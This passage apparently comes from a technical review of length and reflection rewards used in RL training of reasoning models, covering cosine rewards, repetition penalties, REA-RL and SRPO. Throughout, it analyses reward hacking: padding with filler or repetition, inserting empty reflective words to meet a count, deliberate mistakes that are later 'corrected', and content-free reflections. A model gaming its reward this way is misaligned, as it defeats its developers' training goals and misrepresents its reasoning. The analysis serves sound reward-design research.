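Yeo and colleagues wanted a right answer to earn more than a wrong one, a short right answer to earn more than a long one, and a long wrong answer to lose less than a short one. They hoped that the lighter penalty for long wrong answers would make the model think longer about problems it was likely to get wrong. Half a cosine wave gives a smooth curve between two endpoints:

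$$R = r_L + \frac{1}{2}(r_0 - r_L)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response, $L_{\max}$ is the limit, $r_0$ is the reward at zero length and $r_L$ is the reward just below the limit. In the main experiments, the reward for a right answer falls from 2 to 1 as the response gets longer, and the reward for a wrong answer rises from −10 to 0. Any response that reaches the limit gets −10. (The paper's formulas list the endpoints in an order that would swap them, so anyone copying the code from the paper should check that a short right answer gets 2.)

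| Length of response | Right answer | Wrong answer | Confidence needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 2.00 | −10.00 | 83% |
| 3,584 tokens (a quarter of the limit) | 1.85 | −8.54 | 82% |
| 7,168 tokens (half) | 1.50 | −5.00 | 77% |
| 10,752 tokens (three quarters) | 1.15 | −1.46 | 56% |
| Just below the limit | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The last column illustrates what Yeo and colleagues call "trained risk aversion". At half the limit, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects a reward of $1.5p - 5(1-p)$, which is positive only if $p$ is above 77%. The threshold is 83% for a very short answer and close to zero for one just below the limit. A model trained on this reward should learn to answer early only when it is fairly sure.

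Breaking even is not quite the right test, though, because the model has no option that pays zero. It can answer now, keep writing, or run into the limit. With these settings, its expected reward for answering at length $L$ is

$$p + \frac{1}{2}(11p - 10)\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The cosine factor shrinks as the response gets longer. If $p$ is below 10/11 (about 91%), $11p - 10$ is negative, so the expected reward rises with length even if the extra tokens don't improve accuracy. With a 70% chance of being correct, the expected reward is −1.26 at a quarter of the length limit and −0.45 at half, so adding 3,584 tokens of filler raises it by 0.81. Real thinking would raise it more, because it would also increase $p$, but filler is easier to write.

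### What the cosine reward did to scores

On the fine-tuned Llama, the cosine reward kept both response length and training accuracy much steadier than the plain reward, and benchmark scores improved. The conference version of the same paper, *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2025), added a larger test. (Shiming Yang and Edward Yeo are the same person.) This test trained the base model Qwen-2.5-32B without fine-tuning it first and compared three rewards, one of which added a penalty for repetition.

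| Benchmark | Plain reward (%) | Cosine (%) | Cosine with repetition penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, step 80 | 16.9 | 20.4 | 20.6 |
| MATH-500, step 80 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| TheoremQA, step 80 | 36.6 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000 questions), step 80 | 47.1 | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Average, step 40 | 43.7 | 46.3 | 46.1 |
| Average, step 80 | 45.1 | 46.9 | 46.8 |

The cosine reward was ahead by 1.8 points at step 80, mostly in competition mathematics. It had led by 2.6 points at step 40, so it may have sped up learning more than it raised the model's eventual level. Training with the plain reward had not collapsed on this model either, and its average was still rising when the comparison ended. The cosine reward evidently does more than prevent collapse, but the gain is small and the table doesn't show whether the model checked its work any better.

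Yang and colleagues also report steadier lengths and higher scores for a fine-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. According to their listed settings, this run used both the cosine reward and the repetition penalty, while the plain-reward run used neither, so the improvement can't be credited to the cosine reward alone.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained more from fine-tuning on long worked solutions than from reinforcement learning with the cosine reward and repetition penalty. Fine-tuning raised its average from 21.2% to 47.3%, and reinforcement learning added another 2.4 points. Yeo and colleagues give no score for the plain reward after fine-tuning because that run collapsed.

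With the same number of training samples, Llama did better with a context window of 8,000 tokens than with 4,000, but worse with 16,000 than with 8,000. Yeo and colleagues suggest that a model needs more training to learn to use a larger window.

They also ran the fine-tuned Llama with three other pairs of endpoints. In one run, a wrong answer earned 0 at any length, while the reward for a right answer rose from 0 at zero length to 10 at the limit. A right answer at three quarters of the limit therefore earned almost six times as much as one at a quarter. Responses grew explosively, and benchmark scores suffered because the model was less able to stop in time. The length term in Pradipta's thesis also gave a higher reward to long right answers.

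The other two runs kept the usual curve for wrong answers but raised the reward for right ones, to between 5 and 6 in one run and between 9 and 10 in the other. Responses were longer with the lower reward. Yeo and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, and the break-even points are consistent with that. At a quarter of the length limit, they are 59% with the lower reward and 46% with the higher one. Normalization could also explain the result. Training software commonly normalizes rewards or advantages, and a bigger gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers then makes differences in length count for less. Both explanations predict longer responses with the lower reward, so these runs don't show which is correct.

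### Repetition and the n-gram penalty

With enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself instead of solving them. Yeo and colleagues used the word "alternatively" as a sign that the model was switching to another approach, and this word became rarer at the same time. Length alone was therefore a misleading measure of reasoning, because the model was trying fewer ideas as its responses grew longer.

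This happened most when training accuracy was low, as the formula for the expected reward predicts. The factor $11p - 10$ is −4.5 at $p = 0.5$ and −8.9 at $p = 0.1$, so the same amount of filler raises the expected reward about twice as much at the lower accuracy. Padding therefore raises the expected reward most on difficult problems, where the reward was supposed to make the model work harder.

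Yeo and colleagues responded with a repetition penalty based on n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens. Their program checks every run of 40 tokens in the response and assigns −0.05 to each token in any run that has already appeared. Before discounting, the penalty totals 2 for a single repeated run and 5 for a copied 100-token passage. Stretching a wrong answer from a quarter of the length limit to half raises the reward by only 3.54, so padding by exact copying no longer increases the total reward. Paraphrasing, or changing one word in every run of 40 tokens, would still avoid the penalty.

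The penalty worked better when applied to the repeated tokens than when applied once at the end of the response. Yeo and colleagues also discounted the penalty so that it mainly affected the repetition and the text just before it. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty has 37% of its value 100 tokens earlier and less than 1% 500 tokens earlier. The penalty shortened responses and improved scores on Llama, but barely changed the average score on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen. Yeo and colleagues track the word "alternatively" during training only for a run without the penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty stopped the word's decline.

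Discounting the reward for correctness in the same way made the model give up on approaches too quickly. That reward arrives at the end of the response, so a discount factor of 0.99 gives almost no credit to anything more than a few hundred tokens before the answer. As the factor fell, the model used "alternatively" more often. In one excerpt it proposes an idea, writes "Wait" or "Alternatively", proposes another, and follows none of them through. With both discount factors at 0.99, accuracy on MATH-500 was 47.9%, below the 50.4% the model had scored before reinforcement learning. With no discount on correctness, it was 57.8%. The frequency of "alternatively" is therefore a poor measure of useful reflection, since it rose in a run where the model was getting worse at mathematics and fell in one where the model was gaming its reward.

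Later projects have used several versions of the repetition penalty. *OmniVL-Guard* (2026), which trains a model to detect forged images and text, penalizes a whole response based on the share of its three-token sequences that are repeats. Short sequences such as "the number of" recur naturally in any long text, so this also works as a mild penalty on length. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies its penalty only above a threshold, to avoid penalizing ordinary repetition.

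Neither version would catch a model that repeats an idea in new words. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a judging model. Its reward includes partial credit for reasoning steps, and models often repeat early steps that are known to score in order to earn more. If the judge flags circular reasoning, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the reward unless the response reaches the exact answer. This version depends on the judge recognizing a loop, whereas the n-gram penalty needs only a list of the n-grams that have already appeared.

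### Self-checking in Light-IF

In *Light-IF*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2025) rewarded length because they thought their model's reasoning was lazy. They worked on instructions with many constraints, such as writing exactly ten sentences that include certain words. Models often restated the constraints and wrote that they would check them, then answered without doing so.

They started from Qwen3-1.7B. They call the first stage of training "Zero-RL", although Qwen3-1.7B is already a reasoning model and not a base model in the sense used here. The reward had a correctness score, $R_c$, and a length term that depended on it:

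- A response that scored at least 0.2 for correctness earned $2R_c\,\gamma(L)$.
- A response that scored less lost $\gamma(L)$.
- A response that reached the length limit lost 2, whatever its score.

Here $\gamma$ is another half cosine wave:

$$\gamma(L) = \frac{1 - \cos(\pi L / L_{\max})}{2}$$

The correctness score is between 0.02 and 0.2 for each constraint the response meets, plus 1 if it meets them all. The factor $\gamma$ rises from 0 at zero length to 0.5 at half the length limit and almost 1 just below the limit. If the two terms are simply added, a long response that meets every constraint can receive nearly three times the reward of a very short one that also meets them all.

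Light-IF reverses both slopes of the main cosine reward, so it rewards long correct answers more than short ones and penalizes long wrong answers more than short ones. Rewarding long correct answers more made length explode in Yeo and colleagues' experiment, but Wang and colleagues report that responses first became shorter and then grew along with the correctness score, without exploding. The larger penalty for long wrong answers may have helped, since it removes the incentive to pad a response that is going to fail.

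After this stage, the model's average on IFEval rose from 74.7% to 84.7%, and its score on SuperCLUE, a harder Chinese test of instruction following, rose from 8.1% to 15.7%. Wang and colleagues saw the model start to preview its answers and check them against the constraints. They note that length and correctness rose together. But the reward favors long correct responses, so both would rise together even if length did not improve correctness.

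Wang and colleagues test several parts of their method by removing them, but they don't report a run without the length term. They take the early drop in length as a sign that it would have been hard to elicit the reasoning with a correctness reward alone. They may be right, but the correctness reward could also have taught the model to check its work, because checking is unusually useful in this task. A model can count its sentences, get a definite result, and fix the one that is wrong.

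Their best example of checking works this way. The third word of the fourth sentence had to be "light" or "lights". The model considered "under the neon lights", counted the words, found "neon" in third place and rewrote the sentence as "Under neon lights are whispered stories." This is successful self-verification, since the model repaired a real error before answering. However, the example comes from a 32-billion-parameter model that Wang and colleagues had fine-tuned on a filtered set of responses from their Zero-RL model, DeepSeek-R1 and another commercial model. One of the filters examined the thinking. The model may have learned to count words from those responses rather than from any reward for length.

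### Tying thinking length to answer length

A length reward can also control where a model puts its words. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), a Tencent team separate from the one behind SimpleRL-Zoo, applied zero RL to Qwen3 base models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. They mixed mathematics and science questions with ordinary requests for writing, advice and conversation. The ordinary requests have no automatic check, so a learned reward model scored those responses from −5 to 5.

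Learned reward models tend to favor long answers. The Tencent team found that on ordinary requests, the answers kept getting longer while the thinking before them stayed about the same length. Their main remedy was a penalty on the difference between the two, $y = l_{\text{answer}} - l_{\text{think}}$:

- There is no penalty if the answer is at most 512 tokens longer than the thinking.
- The penalty then grows in a straight line, reaching −1 when the answer is 2,048 tokens longer.
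- It stays at −1 beyond that.

A second penalty, on the answer's length, starts above 1,024 tokens and stops growing at about −1 when the answer reaches 4,096. The team doubled the sum of the two penalties before adding it to the reward.

Suppose a model writes 200 tokens of thinking and a 1,500-token answer. It receives a penalty of 0.51 because the answer is 1,300 tokens longer than the thinking, and 0.375 for the length of the answer itself. The sum is doubled, which gives a total penalty of 1.78. If the model adds 788 tokens of thinking, the penalty on the difference disappears and the total falls to 0.75, so the reward rises by 1.03 whatever those tokens contain.

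With the penalties, thinking and answers grew longer together on ordinary requests, and the answers ended up shorter than in a run without the penalties. The paper gives no benchmark scores for the run without them, so the effect of the extra thinking on answer quality is unknown.

In a run that used the same penalties but trained only on ordinary requests, both the thinking and the answers became abnormally long after about 50 steps, and the team stopped the run at around 150. The design's weakness is that once an answer passes 4,096 tokens, neither penalty increases as the answer gets longer, as long as the thinking keeps pace. Adding mathematics and science questions made the growth gradual. A checker decides the reward on those questions, and wordiness doesn't raise it.

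Learned reward models still caused this problem a year later. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), the training system adds a penalty whenever the model develops a new unwanted behavior. In a creative-writing run, it introduced a penalty for "excessive length inflation" at step 25, had to reintroduce it at step 45, and was still adding penalties for new kinds of padding at step 180.

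### Paying a vision model by the token

The crudest length reward in this group came from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, also known as VisualThinker. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, to answer questions about pictures, such as which of two objects is closer to the camera. Starting from the base version and rewarding only right answers and correct tags, they raised accuracy on CV-Bench, a test of visual reasoning, from 31.4% to 59.5%. Responses grew longer, and the model sometimes questioned itself. In their example, it reaches a conclusion about a bed and a doorway, then adds, "But wait! I can think of something else."

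They then tried the instruction-tuned version of the same model. It reached 66.0%, but its reasoning was trivial. When asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, the model wrote that it would measure the distance to each object, and then answered "box". Accuracy also rose when the team froze the language model and trained only the part that processes images. The instruction-tuned model scored higher than the one with the "aha moment", so visible reflection was not necessary for a good score on this test.

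Zhou and colleagues tried to encourage better reasoning by adding 0.001 per token to the reward. Responses became much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same, and the model often wrote very long responses with no useful content. When asked where a giraffe was in relation to a person, it began with the useful facts that the giraffe was in the foreground and the person was behind it. It then said that the giraffe was not above the person, not below the person, and so on, repeating itself until it ran out of tokens.

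A reward of 0.001 is small next to the 1 for a right answer, but the team used GRPO, so its size cancels when the responses in a group would otherwise earn equal rewards. If all eight responses to a question are right, and seven have 50 tokens while the other has 100, the longer one gets an advantage of +2.65.

Repeating until the limit isn't the best way to exploit this reward, because a response that never stops gives no answer and so loses the accuracy and format rewards, worth 1 each. In the team's main run, where the limit was 700 tokens, an endless response would earn only 0.7, compared with a little over 2 for a short right answer. Either the length experiment had a much higher limit, or training had taught the model to keep going and it could no longer stop in time, as happened to Llama when longer right answers earned more.

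Adding worked examples helped more than rewarding length. *VisualThinker*, a later version of the paper, reports 70.6% on CV-Bench after the team added a small number of these examples before reinforcement learning. These results come from one small model with short responses, so they don't rule out that a better-designed length reward could work. Zhou and colleagues caution that their failed attempts don't show that instruction-tuned models can't learn to reason about images.

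### Penalties for excess length

Other developers start with models that already reason at great length and reward them for being brief. A length penalty can remove useful checks along with filler. In *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by penalizing reflective words as well as length. A right answer earns 1 minus two penalties, one for using more reflective words than other right answers to the same question and one for being longer than them. A wrong answer earns 0, so the model gains nothing by shortening it. The researchers avoided GRPO because they considered it unstable with length penalties.

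They tested the two penalties on a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1:

| Penalties | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length |
|---|---|---|
| Reflective words and length | +5.8 | −53.1% |
| Reflective words only | +5.6 | −29.6% |
| Length only | +1.4 | −58.1% |

Penalizing reflective words gave nearly all of the gain in accuracy, and the length penalty did most to shorten responses. Much of this model's reflection was evidently unnecessary. But some of the gain may have come from shorter responses reaching an answer before they were cut off. Yu and colleagues tested with a context window of 16,000 tokens, and the original model's responses to AIME problems averaged more than 12,000, so many of them probably hit the limit. The trained model may also still check its work using words that weren't penalized.

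Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, don't use a word list. Their method, SWAP, estimates how much each part of the reasoning contributes and puts most of the length penalty on the parts that contribute least. It has four stages:

1. The program cuts the reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens.
2. After each step, it measures how likely the model now considers the correct answer. The change in the log-probability is the step's gain, $g_k$.
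3. It compares the response's length $L$ with $L_{\text{target}}$, the median length of the right answers in the group. A longer response gets a total penalty of $P = (L - L_{\text{target}})/L_{\text{target}}$.
4. It divides $P$ among the steps in proportion to $e^{-g_k/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls how unequal the shares are.

Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens and a correct response uses 1,400, split into four steps with gains of 2, 0, 0 and 1. The total penalty is 0.4. With $\tau = 1$, the two steps with no gain each receive 0.16 of this penalty, the last step receives 0.06 and the first receives 0.02. Each step also gets a progress reward if it makes the correct answer more likely than it was after any earlier step. These step rewards apply only when the final answer is correct, while the ordinary outcome reward applies to every response.

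Under SWAP, a step that introduces a mistake makes the correct answer less likely and takes a large share of any penalty. The step that repairs the mistake has a high gain and takes little of the penalty, although it earns no progress reward if it only restores progress the model had already made. A check that confirms a correct result may gain almost nothing, so SWAP treats it much like filler. Discouraging checks that find no error is reasonable on any single response, but it's impossible to tell in advance which checks those will be.

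Compared with the original models, SWAP shortened responses by about half and improved accuracy. On six benchmarks, the average for a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 42.3% to 46.5%, while its responses fell from 9,988 tokens to 4,367. Li and colleagues also varied the reward for this model:

| Reward | Average accuracy (%) | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome, with one penalty for the whole response | 42.6 | 5,146 |
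| Outcome and progress, no length penalty | 45.7 | 6,613 |
| Outcome and progress, penalty spread evenly over steps | 46.3 | 5,499 |
| Outcome and progress, penalty weighted by gain (SWAP) | 46.5 | 4,367 |

The model reached 45.7% accuracy without any length penalty, so the progress reward accounts for most of the improvement in accuracy. Weighting the penalty by gain instead of spreading it evenly saved another fifth of the tokens, at about the same accuracy. On the larger model, Qwen3-14B, ordinary GRPO reached 77.4% and SWAP 77.6%, but SWAP's responses were 38% shorter.

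Li and colleagues also tested whether their measure identifies the steps that matter. They took 570 responses with right answers, deleted one late step from each and let the model continue from there. Deleting a high-scoring step lowered accuracy by 11.6 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for a random step and 1.3 for a low-scoring step. This test is better evidence than a word count because it measures the effect on the answer. However, it covers only responses that succeeded, and a check is most valuable in a response that would otherwise fail.

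A second test suggests that low-scoring steps can still help when the model is unlikely to solve the problem. When the model had less than a 25% chance of solving it from a given point, adding a high-scoring step raised that chance by 29 percentage points, and adding a low-scoring step raised it by 14. When the chance was between 50% and 75%, low-scoring steps added nothing. This fits the paper's finding that giving the step rewards too much weight hurt accuracy most on the AIME problems, which were among the hardest in the set.

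## Rewards for reflective words and useful reflection: REA-RL and SRPO

A length penalty can train a model to stop checking its work. Two projects from mid-2025 rewarded reflection directly to preserve or improve this checking. In *REA-RL*, Deng, Jiao and colleagues (2025) counted reflective words and penalized responses that had too few. In *SRPO*, Wan, Dou and colleagues (2025) had a model answer, reflect and answer again, and tied part of the reward to whether the second answer was right. Neither reward depends on whether the reasoning in the reflection is sound.

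### Why REA-RL needed a reflection term

Deng and colleagues wanted shorter responses from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They trained it with GRPO on about 30,000 maths questions, with four responses to each, and borrowed a length reward from another reasoning model, Kimi K1.5:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

Here $L$ is the length of the response, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the lengths of the shortest and longest responses in the group. A right answer earns $1 + \lambda$, so the shortest response can earn 2 and the longest at most 1. A wrong answer earns $\lambda$, capped at 0.5.

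This reward cut the length of responses by 43%, but average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell from 80.4% to 76.9%. Reflection became much rarer on easy questions. On GSM8K, the original model wrote a reflective word about every 105 tokens, and the trained model wrote one about every 814. In one response, the trained model made an error in its 103-token plan and never went back to it. On AIME 2024, the spacing rose only from 85 tokens to 99. Deng and colleagues explain that the model needs reflection to solve hard problems, so the accuracy reward preserves reflection there.

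GRPO's tie effect helps explain why the easy questions suffered. When all four answers to a question are right, they differ in reward only because of length. Deng and colleagues kept only questions that the original model had solved at least once in four attempts, and it had solved about 63% of those in all four. So in most groups early in training, a response could gain only by being shorter than the others.

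### The word-density reward

The reflection term counts four words: "wait", "alternatively", "check" and "but". Words that occur close together count once, so a model gains nothing by writing "wait" three times in a row. The reward is

$$R_{\text{reflect}} = \min\left(0,\ \frac{D}{D_{0.2}} - 1\right), \qquad D = \frac{N_{\text{reflect}}}{N_{\text{token}}}$$

where $D$ is the number of reflective words per token and $D_{0.2}$ is the density at the 20th percentile of the training data, which was one reflective word per 225 tokens. A response with no reflective words gets −1. The penalty shrinks to zero at the threshold and stays there, so a model has no reason to reflect more than that. Deng and colleagues also changed the length reward to give wrong answers nothing, because they did not want to encourage short answers to questions that needed more thought.

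Suppose a model gives these four responses to a question. The last column shows what the advantages would be without the reflection term.

| Response | Accuracy | Length | Reflection | Total | Advantage | Without reflection term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 300 tokens, no reflective words | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +0.11 | +1.00 |
| Right, 900 tokens, 3 reflective words | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 | +0.55 | +0.33 |
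| Right, 900 tokens, 4 reflective words | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | +0.99 | +0.33 |
| Wrong, 1,500 tokens, 10 reflective words | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.65 | −1.67 |

The reflection term drops the shortest response from first place to third. It also separates the rewards of the two 900-token responses by 0.25, a quarter of the reward for a right answer, even though the responses might contain the same reasoning and differ by a single "but".

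### Scores with and without the reflection term

Deng and colleagues tested the reward on GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2024, the 2023 AMC (a US competition), and questions from the 2023 Gaokao (the Chinese college entrance exam). The table gives averages with responses limited to 16,000 tokens.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) | Length (% of original) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.4 | 100 |
| Accuracy only | 81.2 | 102 |
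| Accuracy and original length reward | 76.9 | 57 |
| Accuracy and revised length reward | 77.4 | 51 |
| Accuracy, original length reward and reflection | 81.6 | 84 |
| Accuracy, revised length reward and reflection | 82.1 | 72 |

With the revised length reward, adding the reflection term raised accuracy by almost 5 points. The gains were 12.5 points on the Gaokao questions, 6.7 on GSM8K and 3.6 on MATH-500, but only about half a point on the AMC and AIME problems. The term mostly restored accuracy that the length reward had reduced on easier questions. Compared with training on accuracy alone, the full reward improved average accuracy by only 0.9 points but made responses about 30% shorter.

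The reflection term may have restored some of the accuracy by making responses longer, since responses with it were considerably longer than those without it. A weaker length penalty might have done the same without counting any words. Deng and colleagues didn't test this directly, but they did evaluate a model that Arora and Zanette had trained with a different length reward. Its responses were about as long as those of the model with the reflection reward (71% of the original length), but it scored 79.2%, 2.9 points lower. This suggests that the reflective words, or something that came with them, improved accuracy, though the two models also differed in their training.

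Raising the threshold to the 40th percentile, which required a reflective word every 157 tokens, didn't help. When Deng and colleagues tried this with the original length reward, responses grew back almost to their original length, and accuracy was 81.0%, slightly lower than with the 20th percentile. They conclude that the reward works by discouraging responses with no reflection, and that more reflection isn't better in itself.

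Yu and colleagues improved a similar, smaller model by penalizing unusually heavy use of reflective words, whereas REA-RL penalizes responses that use hardly any. Despite their apparent conflict, both results could hold if accuracy suffers at either extreme.

REA-RL's second component shortens the responses themselves. It uses another 7-billion-parameter model, which Deng and colleagues trained to find where a response first reaches its answer. During training, REA-RL cuts the response there, has the main model finish it, and adds the shorter version to the group. Using both components shortened responses by 36%, with an average accuracy of 80.7%. Using only the reward for reflective words gave higher accuracy but saved fewer tokens.

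### Padding and leftover reflection

A model could satisfy the word count easily. In the example above, one "but" would raise the 300-token response's reflection reward from −1 to −0.25, and a second one, far enough from the first, would bring it to 0. In a response of 225 tokens or fewer, a single "but" is enough to reach 0. The "but" needn't signal any doubt, and in a response to a question about someone paying by check, the word "check" could count too.

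Deng and colleagues did not test for this kind of padding. Their trained model wrote a reflective word about every 142 tokens on GSM8K, less often than the original model, so the reward did not cause a large increase in such words. But a few empty words would be enough to meet the low threshold, and they would be hard to notice in an average. The average counts words from the same list as the reward, so it cannot show whether the model was checking anything.

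The paper comes closest to measuring the quality of reflection with a deletion test. A 32-billion-parameter model finds the first point where a response contains an answer, and the program deletes the rest of the thinking and forces a final answer. For the original model, this removed 24% of the tokens and barely changed accuracy. For the model trained with the reflection reward, it removed 19% and lowered accuracy from 82.1% to 81.5%. Deng and colleagues take the text after the first answer as evidence that the trained model kept its ability to reflect. It did keep reflecting, but this later reflection evidently improved few final answers.

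The test leaves out reflection before the first answer, and that reflection could be more useful. Deng and colleagues also tried cutting the original model's responses at the first sentence that opened with a reflective word. Accuracy fell to 38.7%, and to 2.1% on AIME 2024. Reflective words often appear in the middle of a solution, so this cut also removed a lot of ordinary working. The drop is good evidence against using such words to decide where to stop a response, but it can't isolate the value of the reflection.

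### SRPO's supervised stage

Wan and colleagues used Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, which process images as well as text. They doubted that reinforcement learning alone could teach a model to reflect well if it had not learned to in pretraining, so they started training with worked examples.

Wan and colleagues sampled 100,000 visual questions from three datasets and had the two Qwen models answer them. They selected 10,000 of the responses, about 30% of them right and 70% wrong. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote a critique of each one after receiving the question, the model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. They then fine-tuned the models with one pass through examples that each contained the first response, the critique and the correct answer.

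The critic, o4-mini, had the correct answer, so it could check at once whether there was an error to look for. A model trained to imitate its critiques learns what a correction looks like, but it has to find the error without being given the answer.

The choice of examples could also teach the model to make a mistake first. The training loss, as the paper defines it, covers the whole example, including the first response, so the model practises writing first answers that are mostly wrong and then correcting them. Wan and colleagues needed mistakes in the data so that the critiques would have something to fix.

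### SRPO's reward

In the reinforcement learning stage, the prompt asks for reasoning and an answer, then a reflection, then new reasoning and a second answer. The reward adds five terms:

- Format pays 0.5 for putting the reasoning in thinking tags.
- Accuracy pays 0.5 if the first answer is right.
- Reflection format pays 0.25 for putting the reflection in its own tags.
- Effectiveness pays between −0.25 and 0.5, depending on how the second answer compares with the first.
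- Length pays up to 0.1 for a response close to a target length.

The effectiveness term is the most important one for reflection. Its value depends on both answers, so it helps to add it to the accuracy term:

| First answer | Second answer | Accuracy | Effectiveness | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right (kept) | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0.75 |
| Wrong | Right (fixed) | 0 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Right | Wrong (spoiled) | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
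| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These sums follow a simple rule. Let $a_1$ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 otherwise, and let $a_2$ be the same for the second answer. Then

$$R_{\text{accuracy}} + I_{\text{eff}} = 0.25\,a_1 + 0.5\,a_2$$

where $I_{\text{eff}}$ is the effectiveness term. The combined reward contains no separate payment for improvement. A right second answer adds 0.5 whether the reflection repaired a mistake or the model just repeated what it had already written. For all its four cases, SRPO rewards two answers and gives the second twice the weight of the first.

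The length term is

$$f_{\text{len}} = \exp\left(-\frac{2\,|L - T_{\text{target}}|}{T_{\max} - T_{\text{target}}}\right)$$

with a weight of 0.1. The target $T_{\text{target}}$ is twice the length of the first solution, and $T_{\max}$ is 2.5 times that length. If the first solution has 200 tokens, the model earns the full 0.1 by writing another 200 tokens of reflection and new reasoning. If it writes 100 or 300 tokens instead, it earns only about 0.014. The target is the same whether or not the first solution had a mistake in it.

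### Deliberate mistakes and empty reflections

A reward for fixing mistakes might encourage a model to make mistakes in order to fix them. SRPO's effectiveness term would have this problem on its own, because it gives 0.5 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.25 for keeping a right one. The accuracy term prevents this. With the two terms added together, a response gets 0.75 for giving the right answer both times and 0.5 for giving a wrong answer and then fixing it. If six responses in a group of eight keep a right answer, two fix a wrong one, and the other reward terms are equal, the two that fix it each get an advantage of −1.73.

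This protection depends on scoring the first answer. If a developer kept the effectiveness term but applied the accuracy reward to the final answer, as most recipes do, a planned mistake that is then corrected would earn 1, more than the 0.75 for an answer that was right from the start.

Even in SRPO, a deliberate mistake could increase the total reward if it made the second answer much better. If the first answer would otherwise be right 60% of the time, getting it wrong on purpose lowers the reward by 0.15 on average, so the second answer's accuracy would have to rise by more than 30 percentage points to make up for it. That seems unlikely, but the supervised stage has already taught the model this pattern.

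Wan and colleagues did not test for deliberate mistakes. The obvious test is to compare the accuracy of first answers before and after each stage, and with that of a model trained by ordinary GRPO. Their training plots are some indirect evidence against such mistakes, since they show a consistently higher accuracy reward for SRPO than for the baselines. If the plots show the accuracy term as the paper defines it, SRPO's first answers were right more often, whereas deliberate mistakes would have made them right less often.

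Empty reflection is a more plausible exploit. Once the first answer is right, the model can get the maximum reward of 1.6 by writing anything of the right length between the reflection tags and then repeating its answer. The example in the prompt comes close to this. It adds 1 and 1, gets 2, reflects that "The reasoning is correct but too brief", and gets 2 again with a longer explanation. The length term limits verbosity, but after a right answer nothing in the reward distinguishes an empty reflection from a careful check, although Wan and colleagues argue that the reward discourages both empty and verbose reflections.

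The length term also decides the ranking when responses in a group are otherwise tied. Wan and colleagues filter out questions that the model almost always or almost never solves, which should make such ties less common.

### What SRPO's reflection terms added

Wan and colleagues compared several versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on five tests. Three test visual maths (MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision), one covers many academic subjects (MMMU-Pro), and one consists of physics questions.

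| Training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 44.4 |
| SRPO without reflection-aware reinforcement learning | 46.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 49.8 |
| GRPO with two rounds of thinking | 50.3 |
| SRPO without the supervised stage | 51.2 |
| SRPO without the effectiveness term | 52.0 |
| SRPO without the length term | 53.1 |
| Full SRPO | 53.5 |

Removing the effectiveness term lowered performance by 1.5 points, and Wan and colleagues conclude that the model depends on a signal about the quality of its reflection. A simpler explanation is that the accuracy term covers only the first answer, so without the effectiveness term a correct second answer gets no reward. The drop shows that rewarding the second answer helps. To show that rewarding corrections in particular helps, the comparison would need a run that gave a fixed reward for any correct second answer.

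The run with two rounds of thinking is a better control. The model thought twice without writing a reflection in between, and was rewarded for consistency between the rounds. Full SRPO beat this run by 3.2 points, but its supervised stage also used o4-mini's critiques and the correct answers. Without that stage, SRPO's lead was 0.9 points, nearly all of it from the physics questions, where it was 5 points ahead. It was 0.7 points ahead on MathVista and slightly behind on the other three tests. Most of SRPO's advantage over a plain second attempt therefore depended on the supervised examples.

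The table has no run with ordinary GRPO after the supervised stage, so it doesn't show what the reflection reward adds to a model that has already seen the examples. The 46.6% appears to be for the fine-tuned model with no reinforcement learning. In a closer comparison, Wan and colleagues started PPO, DAPO and GRPO from the same kind of fine-tuned model, trained for 500 steps, and report that adding self-reflection improved all three. This makes it more likely that the reward itself helped.

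The larger model's score also rose, from 74.7% to 78.5% on MathVista, from 48.5% to 58.9% on MathVerse and from 49.5% to 51.3% on MMMU-Pro. Wan and colleagues did not repeat the ablations at this size, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from reflection.

### The quality of SRPO's reflections

Wan and colleagues claim that SRPO improves the quality of reflection, but they don't measure it across a set of responses. The four examples they print are less encouraging than the scores.

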